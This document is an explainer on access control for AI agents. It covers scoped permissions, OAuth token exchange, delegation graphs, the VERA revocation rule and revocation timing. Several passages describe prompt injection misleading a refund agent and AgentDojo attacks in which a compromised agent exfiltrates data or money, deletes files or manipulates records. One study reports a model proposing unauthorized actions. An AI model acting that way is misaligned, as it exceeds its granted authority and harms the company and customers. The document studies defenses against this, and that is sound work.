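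Okta designed this test to promote its own product and chose the settings for both versions. The results show what can happen when the employee's permissions aren't checked, but a company could add that check to an ordinary application, so not every agent set up this way is necessarily unsafe. The check also helps with revocation. If the company removes an employee's access to salaries, the agent can't get a new token to read them for her, but it can still work for her colleagues.

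When an agent acts for an employee, Microsoft also limits it to what she may do. Okta advertises that it can revoke all of an agent's tokens at once, but the test didn't cover this. Okta also doesn't explain whether each agent has its own credentials, so it's unclear whether a theft from one agent would expose the others.

### What is released and what is in preview

Blueprints, agent identities and the procedures for obtaining tokens are generally available. Microsoft's administration website has a step-by-step form for creating blueprints and agent identities, but Microsoft still labels it a preview. EntraDiff lists several other previews, including policies that ask people to reconfirm an agent or that disable it after a period without use, and alerts about unusual patterns in agents' logins. Conditional Access for agents is available but needs an additional licence, such as Microsoft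 Agent 365.

Older agents may not have agent identities. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without much programming, gave some of them ordinary application records instead. On 24 August 2026, Microsoft began offering a way to move these agents to Agent ID, and in September it started moving some automatically. Until the move is complete, an administrator trying to stop a particular agent may need to search both the list of agents and the much longer list of applications.

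## A refund agent: how narrow permissions are written and enforced

A separate identity lets an administrator stop one agent, but what the agent can do until then depends on its permissions. Services often offer only broad ones. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) describes a customer support agent meant to issue small goodwill refunds. The billing service's only permission that covers refunds, `billing:write`, also lets the agent refund any amount, change any customer's payment method and cancel any subscription. Auth0, which belongs to Okta, sells software for narrowing such permissions, but the problem is the same with other companies' products.

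### A request for 10,000 dollars

Suppose someone asks the agent for a full refund on an order that cost $10,000. The agent's software sends the request with a token that includes `billing:write`. The billing service confirms that the token is valid and covers refunds, then pays without checking the amount against a limit. The payment record looks like one for a legitimate refund.

Auth0's alternative uses OpenFGA, an open-source program that checks whether a given agent may perform a given action on a given item. The company stores a grant there that lets the agent refund this order, up to $50. If the agent tries to refund $10,000, its software checks the request with OpenFGA before calling the billing service. OpenFGA compares the amount with the stored limit and rejects the request. If the request includes its own limit, say $20,000, OpenFGA still uses the stored one, so a misled agent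 can't raise its limit that way.

The company can also restrict refunds to customers who have an open support ticket with the agent. The agent has no refund token between tasks. Its software gets one only after a check confirms that the customer has an open ticket, and that token covers one customer and expires within minutes.

| Limit | `billing:write` | Narrow permission |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refunds, payment methods, subscriptions | Refunds |
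| Customer | Anyone | A customer with an open ticket |
| Amount | Any | Up to $50 per refund |
| Time | Until someone withdraws it | A few minutes |
| A $10,000 refund | The service pays it | The check refuses it, or a person decides |

When a refund needs a person's approval, Auth0's product sends a phone notification that shows the amount, the customer and the order. If the person approves, the agent gets a token that works only for that refund. If nobody answers, the agent can't issue the refund.

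A limit of $50 per refund doesn't cap the total, since 200 refunds of $50 add up to $10,000. The company also needs to limit the number of refunds or their sum. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) proposes permissions that fix the recipient, the amount and the number of uses. Once the agent has made the one payment that such a permission allows, the same request fails if the agent repeats it.

### From a label to a structured request

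In OAuth, a permission is usually a short text label called a scope, such as `billing:write`. Each service decides what its scopes mean. Scopes are adequate for simple choices, such as letting a program read someone's profile. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) gives a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant as an example of what scopes can't express well. A service could add separate scopes for refunds under $50 and under $100, but Auth0 warns that the number of scopes would soon become very large.

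A token should also work at only one service, as Entra's do. Otherwise, a general permission such as `read` might open both an email account and a document store, if both accept tokens from the same issuer. To prevent this, the issuer names the intended service in the token, and every other service refuses it. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues point out in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that when a program requests one token for several services, every permission in the token applies at all of them.

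The standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, RFC 9396, lets a program describe the permission it wants in a structured form. A small refund might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "refund",
  "locations": ["https://billing.example.com"],
  "actions": ["issue"],
  "identifier": "order-12345",
  "maxAmount": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "50.00"}
}
```

The standard supplies the fields for location, action and identifier, but the billing service's developers would have to define the refund type and the maximum amount. The server that issues tokens must reject a request with a field it doesn't recognise, so a misspelt limit causes an error instead of being ignored. The server gives the approved details to the billing service, either inside the token or when the service looks the token up, and the service checks each refund against them.

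Because each service defines its own permission types, a program has to learn them from documentation or a private agreement. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for services to publish these types. No standard method exists for deciding whether one request is narrower than another. For example, permission to write may include permission to read at one service but not at another.

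These narrow permissions don't work if the billing service supports only `billing:write`. In that case, the company can put a gateway in front of the service. This program holds the `billing:write` credential, checks the customer and amount in each of the agent's calls, and forwards only acceptable refunds. If the agent also has that credential, it can bypass the gateway and the $50 limit.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey from November, describes a similar loss with email. A user permits an agent to send one summary to one person, but the system converts this permission into a general credential for sending mail. The mail service checks that credential correctly but will still deliver the summary if the agent sends it to someone else.

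A gateway also brings back the problem of the shared key if several agents issue refunds through it with one credential.

### Naming the employee and the agent

When the support agent acts for an employee, its token should name both, as Entra's tokens do. To get such a token under RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, the agent's software sends the issuing server one token for the employee and another for the agent. The server can check whether the employee's token lists this agent as allowed to act for her. The new token lists the agent as the current actor, and the billing service can refuse a refund if the agent or the employee lacks permission. If the software sends only the employee's token, the new one names only her, and the agent is impersonating her.

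The support agent may pass the refund to a specialised sub-agent. A second exchange can produce a token that lists the sub-agent as the current actor and the support agent as an earlier one. However, the standard by Jones and colleagues requires services to ignore earlier actors when they decide on access. A billing service that follows the standard therefore won't refuse the sub-agent's token just because the company has blocked the support agent.

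Revoking the support agent's token doesn't necessarily revoke the sub-agent's token. The exchange creates no lasting link between the two, and the standard leaves it to implementers whether revoking the first also revokes the second. A company that wants both to stop working has to build that link itself or make the sub-agent's token expire very quickly.

Two proposals would make these chains easier to use. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) sets out a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds rules for preserving and checking the whole chain over several token exchanges. Both are drafts, so a company can't assume that its suppliers support them.

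### Passing on less authority, never more

A sub-agent can use token exchange to request a narrower token, but the standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a rule that would enforce this. Software outside the agents compares the support agent's permissions with the sub-agent's role and grants only the permissions that appear in both.

Suppose the support agent is allowed to read orders and issue refunds for one customer, while the sub-agent's role covers refunds and cancellations for all customers. The sub-agent can issue refunds only for that customer. It can't cancel anything, because the support agent has no cancellation permission to pass on, and it can't read orders, because its own role doesn't include that.

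Muruaga writes a permission as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data and X the forbidden combinations of actions. The rule for a handover is:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

An agent that hands authority to another cannot add to the permitted resources, actions and data, or remove anything from the list of forbidden combinations. No agent in a chain therefore has more authority than the one before it. This applies only to a single chain, not to sub-agents that receive authority from several sources.

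Sub-agents can together exceed a shared limit even when each stays within its own. If the support agent may refund $50 in total and gives two sub-agents a limit of $50 each, neither has a higher limit than the support agent, but together they can refund $100. Zhou and Zhang discuss the same problem with agents that make purchases, and propose a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the allowance before it acts. The system must check what remains and reserve the amount in a single step, or two agents could claim the same money.

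### Where the checks run

The server that issues tokens checks which agent is requesting one, on whose behalf, and what it may request. It often can't check the refund amount, because the agent may not have that figure yet. The agent's software or a gateway can check the amount, customer and remaining allowance just before the call to the billing service. The billing service then checks the token and, if it can, the limits.

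Auth0 advises having the service make its own check in case an intruder controls the agent's software. In the OpenFGA example, a compromised program could check permission for a $40 refund and then send the billing service a request for $10,000. A billing service that enforces the limit itself would catch this, as would a gateway that the intruder doesn't control. Microsoft similarly advised in July 2026 that every service should recheck an agent's permissions on each call rather than rely on the calling program.

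Unlike these checks, an instruction in the prompt, such as "never refund more than $50", only influences what the model requests. It may well prevent some mistakes, but the billing service never receives it, so can't apply it. Text in a customer's email might also lead the model to ignore the instruction. Muruaga cites a test in which all 13 leading models followed hidden instructions at least occasionally, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5% over 272,000 attacks. If a program outside the model enforces the limit, a misled agent can still request a $10,000 refund, but the request fails.

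### Removing one permission

Suppose a support agent has permission to read orders, answer customers and issue refunds. If the finance department finds refunds that nobody can explain, an administrator can revoke the refund permission and leave the others in place. The agent keeps answering questions and can tell customers that a colleague will handle their refunds. If a single permission, `billing:write`, had covered both refunds and subscription cancellations, revoking it would have stopped both.

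How quickly the removal takes effect depends on where the limit is stored. If the software checks OpenFGA before every refund, the deletion takes effect at the next check. A permission written into a token may last until the token expires, as with Microsoft's Entra. Auth0 can stop new token exchanges immediately when a company withdraws a connection, but it lists cancelling tokens already in use as a separate task.

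A narrow grant also leaves less to clean up. If the agent issued 30 refunds during the suspect period, with a limit of $50 each, the loss is at most $1,500, and all the payments went to customers with open tickets. Under `billing:write`, the finance department would also have to check every customer's account for changed payment methods and cancelled subscriptions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can't misuse a credential it was never given. Nobody has to find and revoke such a credential after an incident, either.

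Researchers have given less attention to withdrawing permissions than to granting them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found few that let users edit or revoke a permission they had given. Most of the five commercial agents in the survey did let users do this.

### What narrow permissions cost

Auth0's example grant covers a single order, so a thousand orders would need a thousand grants. The company can avoid this with a rule that allows refunds for any customer with an open ticket, but then if someone forgets to close a ticket, the refund permission stays active. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent, and that teams often grant a broad role to get a trial working and never revisit it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows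 on GitHub, of which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

An agent usually receives its task as text, so software could work out the necessary permissions and write some of these grants. But a task may have no single narrowest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes pairs of permissions where either one is just enough for the task and neither includes the other. For example, the support agent could use either the customer's order history or the payment record to confirm a purchase, and somebody has to decide which is less sensitive.

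Narrow permissions also interrupt people more often, because a legitimate task may need something the grant leaves out. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a professional software background. Some of them wrote reusable rules that told the agent to allow a kind of action, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Under these rules the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond the user's request, and a person had approved 133 of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver. A company therefore shouldn't treat a long record of approvals as evidence that people want the agent to have more access.

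A system can ask for human approval less often by asking only when an agent's permissions would expand. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model revise an agent's rules during a task. A separate program automatically applies revisions that narrow what the agent may do, and requires approval for any that allow something new. In one set of tests, only 6% of revisions needed approval. People would still have to read those requests carefully, since an attacker's attempt to widen the agent's permissions would be among them.

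Narrow permissions can also do harm in combination. If the support agent may both issue refunds and change the bank account they go to, it can send a customer's refund to a thief without exceeding either permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits on combined actions as one of the main remaining gaps.

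### An experiment with a compromised agent

Muruaga's system, covered in Zhou and Zhang's survey, is meant to close part of this gap. Its gateway records what an agent has done in a session and refuses an action that would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading confidential documents and then sending an external email. It also checks that an action fits the declared task and requires approval for high-impact actions.

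Muruaga tested it with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. After the agent's first legitimate call, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly, as if the attacker already controlled the agent, so the test didn't depend on fooling the model. Muruaga ran each of the 609 pairs of a task and an attack with and without the checks.

| Attack | Success without checks | Success with checks |
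|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the type of task | 0% |
| Deleting or destroying something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the checks. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was the same type as the user's task, so the gateway couldn't distinguish the two. The other four deleted files after reading them, a combination that Muruaga hadn't forbidden.

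The checks also blocked legitimate work. Across 949 pairs, the share of user tasks the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused all actions that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. If a company's agent handles hundreds of customers a day, even the smaller drop would send many of them back to human staff.

Someone also has to write the rules. The number is manageable, since each type of task needed three to nine forbidden pairs and up to eight longer sequences. In a separate benchmark, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing a single pair let 39.9% succeed. Muruaga wrote the rules for known benchmarks, whereas a company would have to write them before it knew what an attacker would try. The record of past actions also covers only one session, so an agent could read a document in one session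 and send it out in the next.

The system doesn't check the details of a permitted action. In that separate benchmark, 60.4% of attacks meant to cause direct harm still succeeded, because a single permitted action was enough. If the support agent may issue refunds, a $10,000 refund could also get through unless the company requires approval for every refund. The company would still need a limit on the amount, such as the one in OpenFGA.

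## A shared agent with two sources of authority: the VERA experiments

The invoice agent and the support agent both send searches to the document-search agent, and each has given it permission to read the company's contracts. If the company withdraws the invoice agent's delegation, it has to decide whether the search agent may keep reading contracts for the support agent. If the search agent has passed the permission to another agent, the company also has to decide whether that agent may keep using it.

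In August, *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposed a rule for these decisions and tested it on agent workflows. VERA stands for Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents, where an "edge" is a single delegation from one agent to another. The rule determines who should lose access, but other software has to deliver that decision to every service.

### Delegations as arrows

Liu and colleagues draw each delegation as an arrow from the agent that gives a permission to the agent that receives it. The arrows start from roots, which are sources of authority that everyone involved already trusts, such as the company. An agent has the permission if a path of arrows leads to it from any root.

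Each permission needs its own graph. If one graph mixed permission to read contracts with permission to read price lists, the support agent's delegation for price lists could appear to justify the search agent's access to contracts.

When the company withdraws one delegation, this formula gives the agents that should lose the permission:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the graph, e is the withdrawn arrow, and reach(G) is the set of agents that a path from a root reaches. The backslash means "leaving out", so the affected agents are those that such a path reached before the withdrawal but not after.

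These are exactly the agents whose paths all used the withdrawn arrow. An agent with even one path that avoided the arrow keeps its permission, because that path remains. A program can find the affected agents by searching from the roots twice, once with the arrow and once without it. This took about two milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 agents.

Database designers have used much the same rule for fifty years. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes a method that let users of an IBM database pass on access to a table and withdraw it later. When someone withdrew access, the method in effect traced the remaining grants back to the table's creator. Just counting the remaining grants would miss cases where two users had granted access to each other. After the creator withdraws the original grant, each user still has a grant from the other,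 but neither grant leads back to the creator.

The *REVOKE* page of the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, describes a case like the search agent's. If A and B have both granted C the same privilege and A revokes its grant, C still has the privilege. Liu and colleagues, who don't claim a new algorithm, apply this rule to agents that belong to different organisations and add a way for each organisation to check the result.

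### Withdrawing one delegation, then both

Call the invoice agent A, the support agent B and the search agent C. Suppose C passes foreign-language contracts to D, a translation agent, and has given D permission to read them. The graph has two paths to C:

```
root → A → C → D
root → B → C → D
```

The company first withdraws the delegation from A to C. Nobody loses permission to read contracts, because the path through B still leads to C and on to D. The company then withdraws the delegation from B to C. No path now leads to C or D, so both lose the permission. A and B keep theirs because the company withdrew only what they had passed on.

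A program can get the second result wrong if it checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph. Removing only A → C affects nobody, because B still authorises C, and removing only B → C affects nobody, because A still authorises C. If the program combines these results, it cuts off nobody, and C and D keep access they should have lost.

The results do add up if the program removes the first arrow from its graph before it calculates the effect of the second. The mistake can happen when two administrators work from the same saved copy of the graph, or when a program processes a list of withdrawals in parallel. Liu and colleagues expect combined withdrawals when a company shuts down a project or discovers that a thief has the keys of several parent agents. Their formula avoids the mistake by accepting a set of arrows in place of e and removing them all at once.

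To see how often the mistake matters, the researchers generated 200 random graphs of 80 agents and tried 39,991 combinations of two to four arrows leading into the same agent. Adding up the single results missed at least one agent in 21.25% of cases on average, and five agents at worst. In many of the other cases, the result for one of the arrows already included every affected agent. The percentage depends on how many agents the researchers chose to give several parents, so it doesn't estimate how often a company would make this mistake.

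### Revoking everything downstream

A simpler method revokes C and every agent that received authority through it. Programmers call this revoking a subtree. If the company withdraws only A → C, this method cuts off both C and D. The support agent then can't find documents, even though nobody withdrew its delegation to the search agent. In generated graphs of 2,000 agents, the method wrongly cut off an average of as many as 80 agents per withdrawal.

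Subtree revocation works well when every delegation has a single parent. HashiCorp's *Token authentication* describes how Vault, a program that stores secrets and issues tokens, uses it. A program can use its token to create child tokens, and when an administrator revokes the parent, Vault also revokes all its descendants.

A company could probably avoid over-revocation in such a system by giving the search agent two tokens, one created from A's token and one from B's. Revoking the first would leave the second working. But the search agent would have to use the right token for each request, and D would also need two tokens, so the number of tokens would grow with the number of paths. However, the logs would show on whose authority each search took place.

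Liu and colleagues used the subtree method of the Agent Passport System, a proposed protocol, for their comparison. The protocol's February 2026 draft gave each delegation one parent, but the comparison may no longer describe the protocol. The September draft, *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026), specifies that a revocation invalidates every chain that depends on the revoked delegation, which seems to leave C's separate chain through B intact.

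### Agents in another organisation

Now suppose that only A has authorised C, and that an outside translation company runs D. Withdrawing A's authorisation of C should remove the permission from both C and D. The first company's program finds C on its own list of agents and removes its permission. D isn't on that list, so D keeps the permission.

Existing systems often stop at such a boundary. OAuth revocation, for example, takes place at the server that issued the token.

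VERA addresses this by having each organisation sign its part of the graph. The organisation that runs the delegating agent signs the delegation. The one that runs the receiving agent signs a complete list of the delegations that agent has accepted. When a company withdraws a delegation, it can then send its partners a proof of who loses access:

- For each agent that keeps the permission, the proof includes one intact path from a root.
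- For each agent that loses it, the proof includes the signed list of accepted delegations. The recipient can check that the company has withdrawn each one or that it comes from another agent that loses the permission.
- A signed roster names every agent that had the permission, so the recipient can check that the proof accounts for all of them.

If someone trying to cut off the search agent leaves B → C out of the proof, the recipient can detect the omission because the search agent's signed list includes that delegation. In tests, the prototype rejected all 260 proofs with such omissions and all 500 revocations signed by someone with no right to make them. Checking a proof for 2,000 agents took just under half a second.

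The method does not protect against an organisation that signs a false list. It also requires the partners to agree on who signs the roster and to keep their lists complete, which may be harder than doing the calculation.

### The replay study

Liu and colleagues ran their main experiment in LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents into workflows. They prepared 25 combinations of a workflow and an input, 18 of them about customer support, and ran each 20 times. This produced 500 traces, or records of which agent called which, and 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one parent. In eight, agents from different organisations shared an agent.

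The researchers then replayed the traces and withdrew one delegation at a time, 1,960 times in all. They counted a result as right if it matched the formula exactly.

| Method | Right results | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's formula | 100% | None |
| Revoking the subtree | 35.7% | Cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where another parent still authorised it |
| Searching one organisation | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of access crossed a boundary |

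VERA preserved the shared agent in all 320 of those cases, while subtree revocation preserved it in none. The contrast is less informative than it looks because the researchers selected cases in which a second parent remained, and their rule defines keeping the agent as the right result. The experiment confirms that their software can extract delegations from a real framework and apply the formula to them, but it can't establish that a company should adopt the rule.

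The large numbers also come partly from repetition. The 20 runs of each combination were deterministic, so the 320 cases seem to be 16 different withdrawals, and the 1,960 seem to be 98. Averaged over the 25 combinations, subtree revocation cut off too many agents for 46.9% of delegations (confidence interval 29% to 65%), and the single-organisation search missed agents for 61.6% (46% to 77%). Both figures depend on workflows the researchers designed.

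A method that rechecked every agent against the complete graph also got all 1,960 results right. A company that runs all its own agents and keeps a full record of their delegations therefore doesn't need VERA's signatures and proofs. The signatures and proofs become useful when no organisation can see the whole graph.

To get evidence from outside their own tests, Liu and colleagues extracted 47 graphs from 28 LangGraph applications on GitHub. In 31 of the graphs, at least one step had more than one parent. Only 18 graphs had no loops and could go through the same test. In those, subtree revocation gave a different result from the formula for 54.9% of the arrows. But the arrows show which step can follow another, and a program can hand over work without handing over permission. The applications suggest that shared agents are common. Without records from agents in production, nobody can say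 how often a company withdraws one of several delegations to the same agent, or how much harm a wrong result does.

### If both parents must approve

The formula applies when any one valid source of authority is enough. This works for the search agent, since the support agent can look up a contract without the invoice agent's agreement. But suppose some contracts are confidential, and the company lets C read them only while both A and B authorise it.

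| Withdrawn | Who loses access if one source is enough | Who loses access if both must approve |
|---|---|---|
| A → C | Nobody | C and D |
| Both arrows into C | C and D | C and D |
| Root → A | A | A, C and D |

Under the stricter rule, C needs two approvals and loses one when the company withdraws A → C. VERA's formula would still let C and D read confidential contracts, because a path through B still leads to C. Subtree revocation, which cut off too many agents before, now gives the right result.

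A company could keep the subtraction but change what it subtracts. Before and after the withdrawal, the program would find the agents with enough valid approvals instead of the agents that any path reaches. If C needed two approvals out of three, it would keep its access after the first withdrawal but lose it after the second. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such policies need a different calculation. A program can't work out which rule applies from the graph alone, because two arrows into C look the same under either rule, so somebody has to record the rule with the permission.

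The stricter rule protects confidential contracts by requiring two approvals, but makes it harder to stop one agent without affecting another. As the last row of the table shows, if the company cuts off the invoice agent after a fraud, the support agent can no longer get those contracts through the search agent.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a record that covers both rules. For each agent, it lists the smallest sets of sources that are sufficient. If the record lists {A} and {B}, either source is enough. If it lists only {A, B}, the agent needs both.

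Their record also includes which set an agent is currently relying on. If C is working under A's authority when A withdraws it, C can't continue just because B could have authorised the same work. The system must check the task again and explicitly move it to B's authority, without widening what C may do. Otherwise the search agent could use the permission it has for the support agent to finish a search that only the invoice agent needed. VERA determines whether C still has a valid source of authority, but not whether that source covers a particular task.

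### Why the company is withdrawing the permission

Even when one source is enough, the right result can depend on the reason for the withdrawal. In *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (2014), Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues compare an employee who moves to another job with one who has abused a permission. It makes sense to keep the permissions that the first employee gave to colleagues, but to remove those that the second gave. They describe a classification with eight ways to revoke a permission, and VERA's rule corresponds to only one.

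Suppose A is the only agent that has authorised C, and the company withdraws A's permission because a newer agent will do A's work. VERA's rule removes C's permission as well. Under another of the eight methods, the company removes A's permission but reissues directly to C what A had passed on, so C can keep working.

VERA's rule can also be too lenient. Suppose A has authorised both C and a scheduling agent, and the scheduling agent has also authorised C. If A stops trusting C and withdraws its delegation to C, C keeps the permission through the scheduling agent, whose own authority comes from A. One of the stricter methods also removes delegations to C from any agent whose authority depends on A. Under VERA, an administrator who wants that result would have to find and withdraw the scheduling agent's delegation to C as well.

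### What a list of current permissions leaves out

To apply any of these rules, a company needs a record of who delegated to whom. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why a list of current permissions isn't enough, using two versions of an example in which an agent has scheduled a data export. In the first, an organisation has authorised a manager agent, which has authorised the exporting agent. In the second, the organisation has also authorised the exporting agent directly.

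Before any withdrawal, the same agents have the same permission in both versions. If the organisation then withdraws the manager's permission, the export must stop in the first version but may go ahead in the second. A gateway that stores only a list of authorised agents can't distinguish the two versions.

A more detailed list, showing which agents can reach which others through any chain of delegations, doesn't help either, because it was also identical in the two versions. The direct delegation only added a shortcut to an existing path. A chain of N agents below a root has room for N(N − 1)/2 such shortcuts, and each may be present or absent without changing the list. Ten agents allow 45 shortcuts, so about 35 trillion different sets of delegations produce the same list.

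A complete record of direct delegations solves the problem under Choi and colleagues' basic rules. It needs only one bit for each possible delegation, or N² bits for each permission, which is about 125 kilobytes for 1,000 agents. The difficulty is that somebody has to keep the record from the start, because nobody can reconstruct it from the list of current permissions.

VERA keeps the direct delegations, so it passes this test for its own rule, but other rules need more history. Suppose A authorises C on Monday, C authorises D on Tuesday, and B authorises C on Wednesday. On Thursday the company withdraws A's delegation to C. Under VERA's formula, C and D both keep the permission because there is still a path through B, even though B authorised C only after C had authorised D.

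Griffiths and Wade's database would let C keep the permission but remove it from D. Their rule treats a withdrawn grant as if it had never existed. Without A's grant, C had no permission to pass on when it authorised D on Tuesday. The database therefore has to store the time of each grant, because the current arrows alone would give the wrong answer.

Griffiths and Wade also saw that A might want more control. If A gave C the permission specifically so that C could pass it to D, A may expect D to lose it when A withdraws the grant, whatever B has done. They proposed optional labels that link C's grant to D with the grant it came from. With those labels, withdrawing A's grant also removes D's permission, even if C still has the permission from B.

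The company also has to decide what happens when it reinstates an agent. Suppose B is the only agent that has authorised C, and the company withdraws B's permission during an investigation, then restores it a week later. If the system kept the arrow from B to C, C regains access immediately, without a new decision. If the system deleted the arrow, B has to authorise C again. Choi and colleagues analyse both designs. VERA removes only the arrows that someone has explicitly withdrawn, so C would apparently regain access.

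### Leaving the record to a language model

An agent's developers might let the model keep track of these delegations in its own memory. Choi and colleagues tested whether models could do this, using pairs of invented histories that had the same current permissions but required opposite answers after the same withdrawal. A model got credit only if it answered correctly for both histories.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right when given the full history, but none when given a short extract of the events. The extracts left out the information that distinguished the two cases in each pair, making them identical, so no model could have answered both correctly.

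In another test, two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, read the events in batches and rewrote their notes after each batch, with enough room to store an exact record. Qwen3.6 got 57 of 96 pairs right using its own notes and 94 using an exact record supplied by the researchers. Gemma 4 got 61 and 88. Some notes had lost a delegation that others depended on. In other cases, the researchers' checking program could reach the right answer from the notes, but the model still answered wrongly. Stronger models may keep better notes, but a database can already store the record exactly.

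Choi and colleagues also compared two systems. One carried out whatever Qwen proposed, and the other checked each proposal against a trusted record. In each set of 128 trials, Qwen proposed eight actions it had no authority to take. The first system carried out all eight, and the second blocked all eight.

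## When a revocation has taken effect: an experiment with eight gateways

Once a company has decided which agents should lose a permission, the services that accept it have to start refusing those agents. Access can end because a token expires or because someone revokes it. Expiry needs no message, since the service can read the expiry time in the token, but it may take an hour. Revocation can take effect within seconds, but only if notice of it reaches every program that checks the agent's calls, and a company may wrongly believe that it has.

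### How a service learns that a token is no longer valid

OAuth allows two kinds of access token. One kind is self-contained and carries the permission, the expiry time and the issuer's signature. A service that checks only those, as many do with Entra's tokens, won't detect a revocation. The other kind is a handle, a string that refers to a record the issuer keeps. The service has to look up the handle's permissions with the issuer, so a revocation takes effect at the next call.

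A service can ask about a self-contained token too. Under *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), it sends the token to the issuer, which replies that the token is active or inactive. The service may reuse the answer to save time, but if it does so for a minute, it may accept a revoked token for up to a minute. If it asks on every call instead, it depends on the issuer, and when the issuer is down it has to refuse everyone or accept tokens it hasn't checked.

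*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) lets a program cancel a token it holds. The program sends the token to the issuer, which confirms that it issued the token to that program, cancels it and reports success. This suits a user who logs out or uninstalls an application. It is less useful against a misled agent, because the agent's own software would have to make the request. Issuers can also cancel tokens without such a request, and an administrator would probably rely on that.

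A success reply doesn't guarantee that the agent has lost access. RFC 7009 requires issuers to be able to cancel refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If an issuer can cancel only refresh tokens, the agent gets no new access tokens but can keep using the one it has. The issuer also reports success when it receives an invalid token, so a script that garbles the token gets the same reply as one that sends it correctly. RFC 7009 adds that some servers may learn of a cancellation later than others. For self-contained tokens, somebody also has to tell the services about the cancellation, and in 2013 there was no standard way to do that.

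The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) defines how a sender delivers notices to a receiver, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events that they announce. The OpenID Foundation approved both specifications as final in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real-time digital identity security signals*. The sender can push each event to the receiver, or the receiver can poll the sender for new events.

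*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) covers "human or robotic users". Its events include one for a revoked session and one for a change to the information in a token, such as the holder's role. A service could learn from the second that an agent has lost a single permission.

*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) lets each organisation that receives one of these events decide whether to enforce it or treat it as information. Under the standard for pushed events, *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues), a receiver should acknowledge an event as soon as it has validated and stored it, and do any further work afterward. The acknowledgement therefore confirms that the receiver has the event, but the receiver may not yet have started refusing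 calls. After acknowledging an event, the receiver can't count on the sender to send it again.

### How many more calls an agent can make

Suppose the invoice agent makes two calls a second with a self-contained token that lasts 15 minutes. The security team decides to cut it off, and the issuer takes five seconds to stop giving it new tokens. In the worst case, the agent renews its token at the end of those five seconds and can then use it for another 900:

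2 × (5 + 900) = 1,810 calls

If an event reaches the accounts service after five seconds and the service enforces it immediately, the agent can make only ten more calls. Without such an event, the company can reduce the number of calls by shortening the token's lifetime.

| Token lifetime | Most calls after the decision | Token requests per agent per hour | Effect of a ten-minute outage at the issuer |
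|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 7,210 | 1 | About one agent in six loses access for part of it |
| 15 minutes | 1,810 | 4 | About two agents in three lose access for part of it |
| 5 minutes | 610 | 12 | All agents lose access for at least five minutes |
| 1 minute | 130 | 60 | All agents lose access for at least nine minutes |

The last column assumes that agents renew their tokens only when they expire, and that the expiry times are evenly spread. Agents that renew earlier still have some time left on their current tokens if a renewal fails. Even so, a brief fault at the issuer can cut off a company's support agent if its tokens last one minute, without anyone meaning to revoke its access. Each renewal also delays the agent's work. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes five-minute tokens as practical if the agent can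 finish its transactions quickly.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that an agent's speed should itself count as a security risk. A one-minute delay in revoking access allows 60 actions at one per second, a typical pace for a person, but 600,000 at 10,000 calls per second, which software can make. Parakhin simulated an agent that made 100 calls per unit of time. It made 6,000 unauthorised calls when its token lasted 60 units, 500 when a revocation message took five units to arrive, and 50 when the token allowed only 50 calls in total. These results follow from the formulas, so the simulation mainly confirms the arithmetic.

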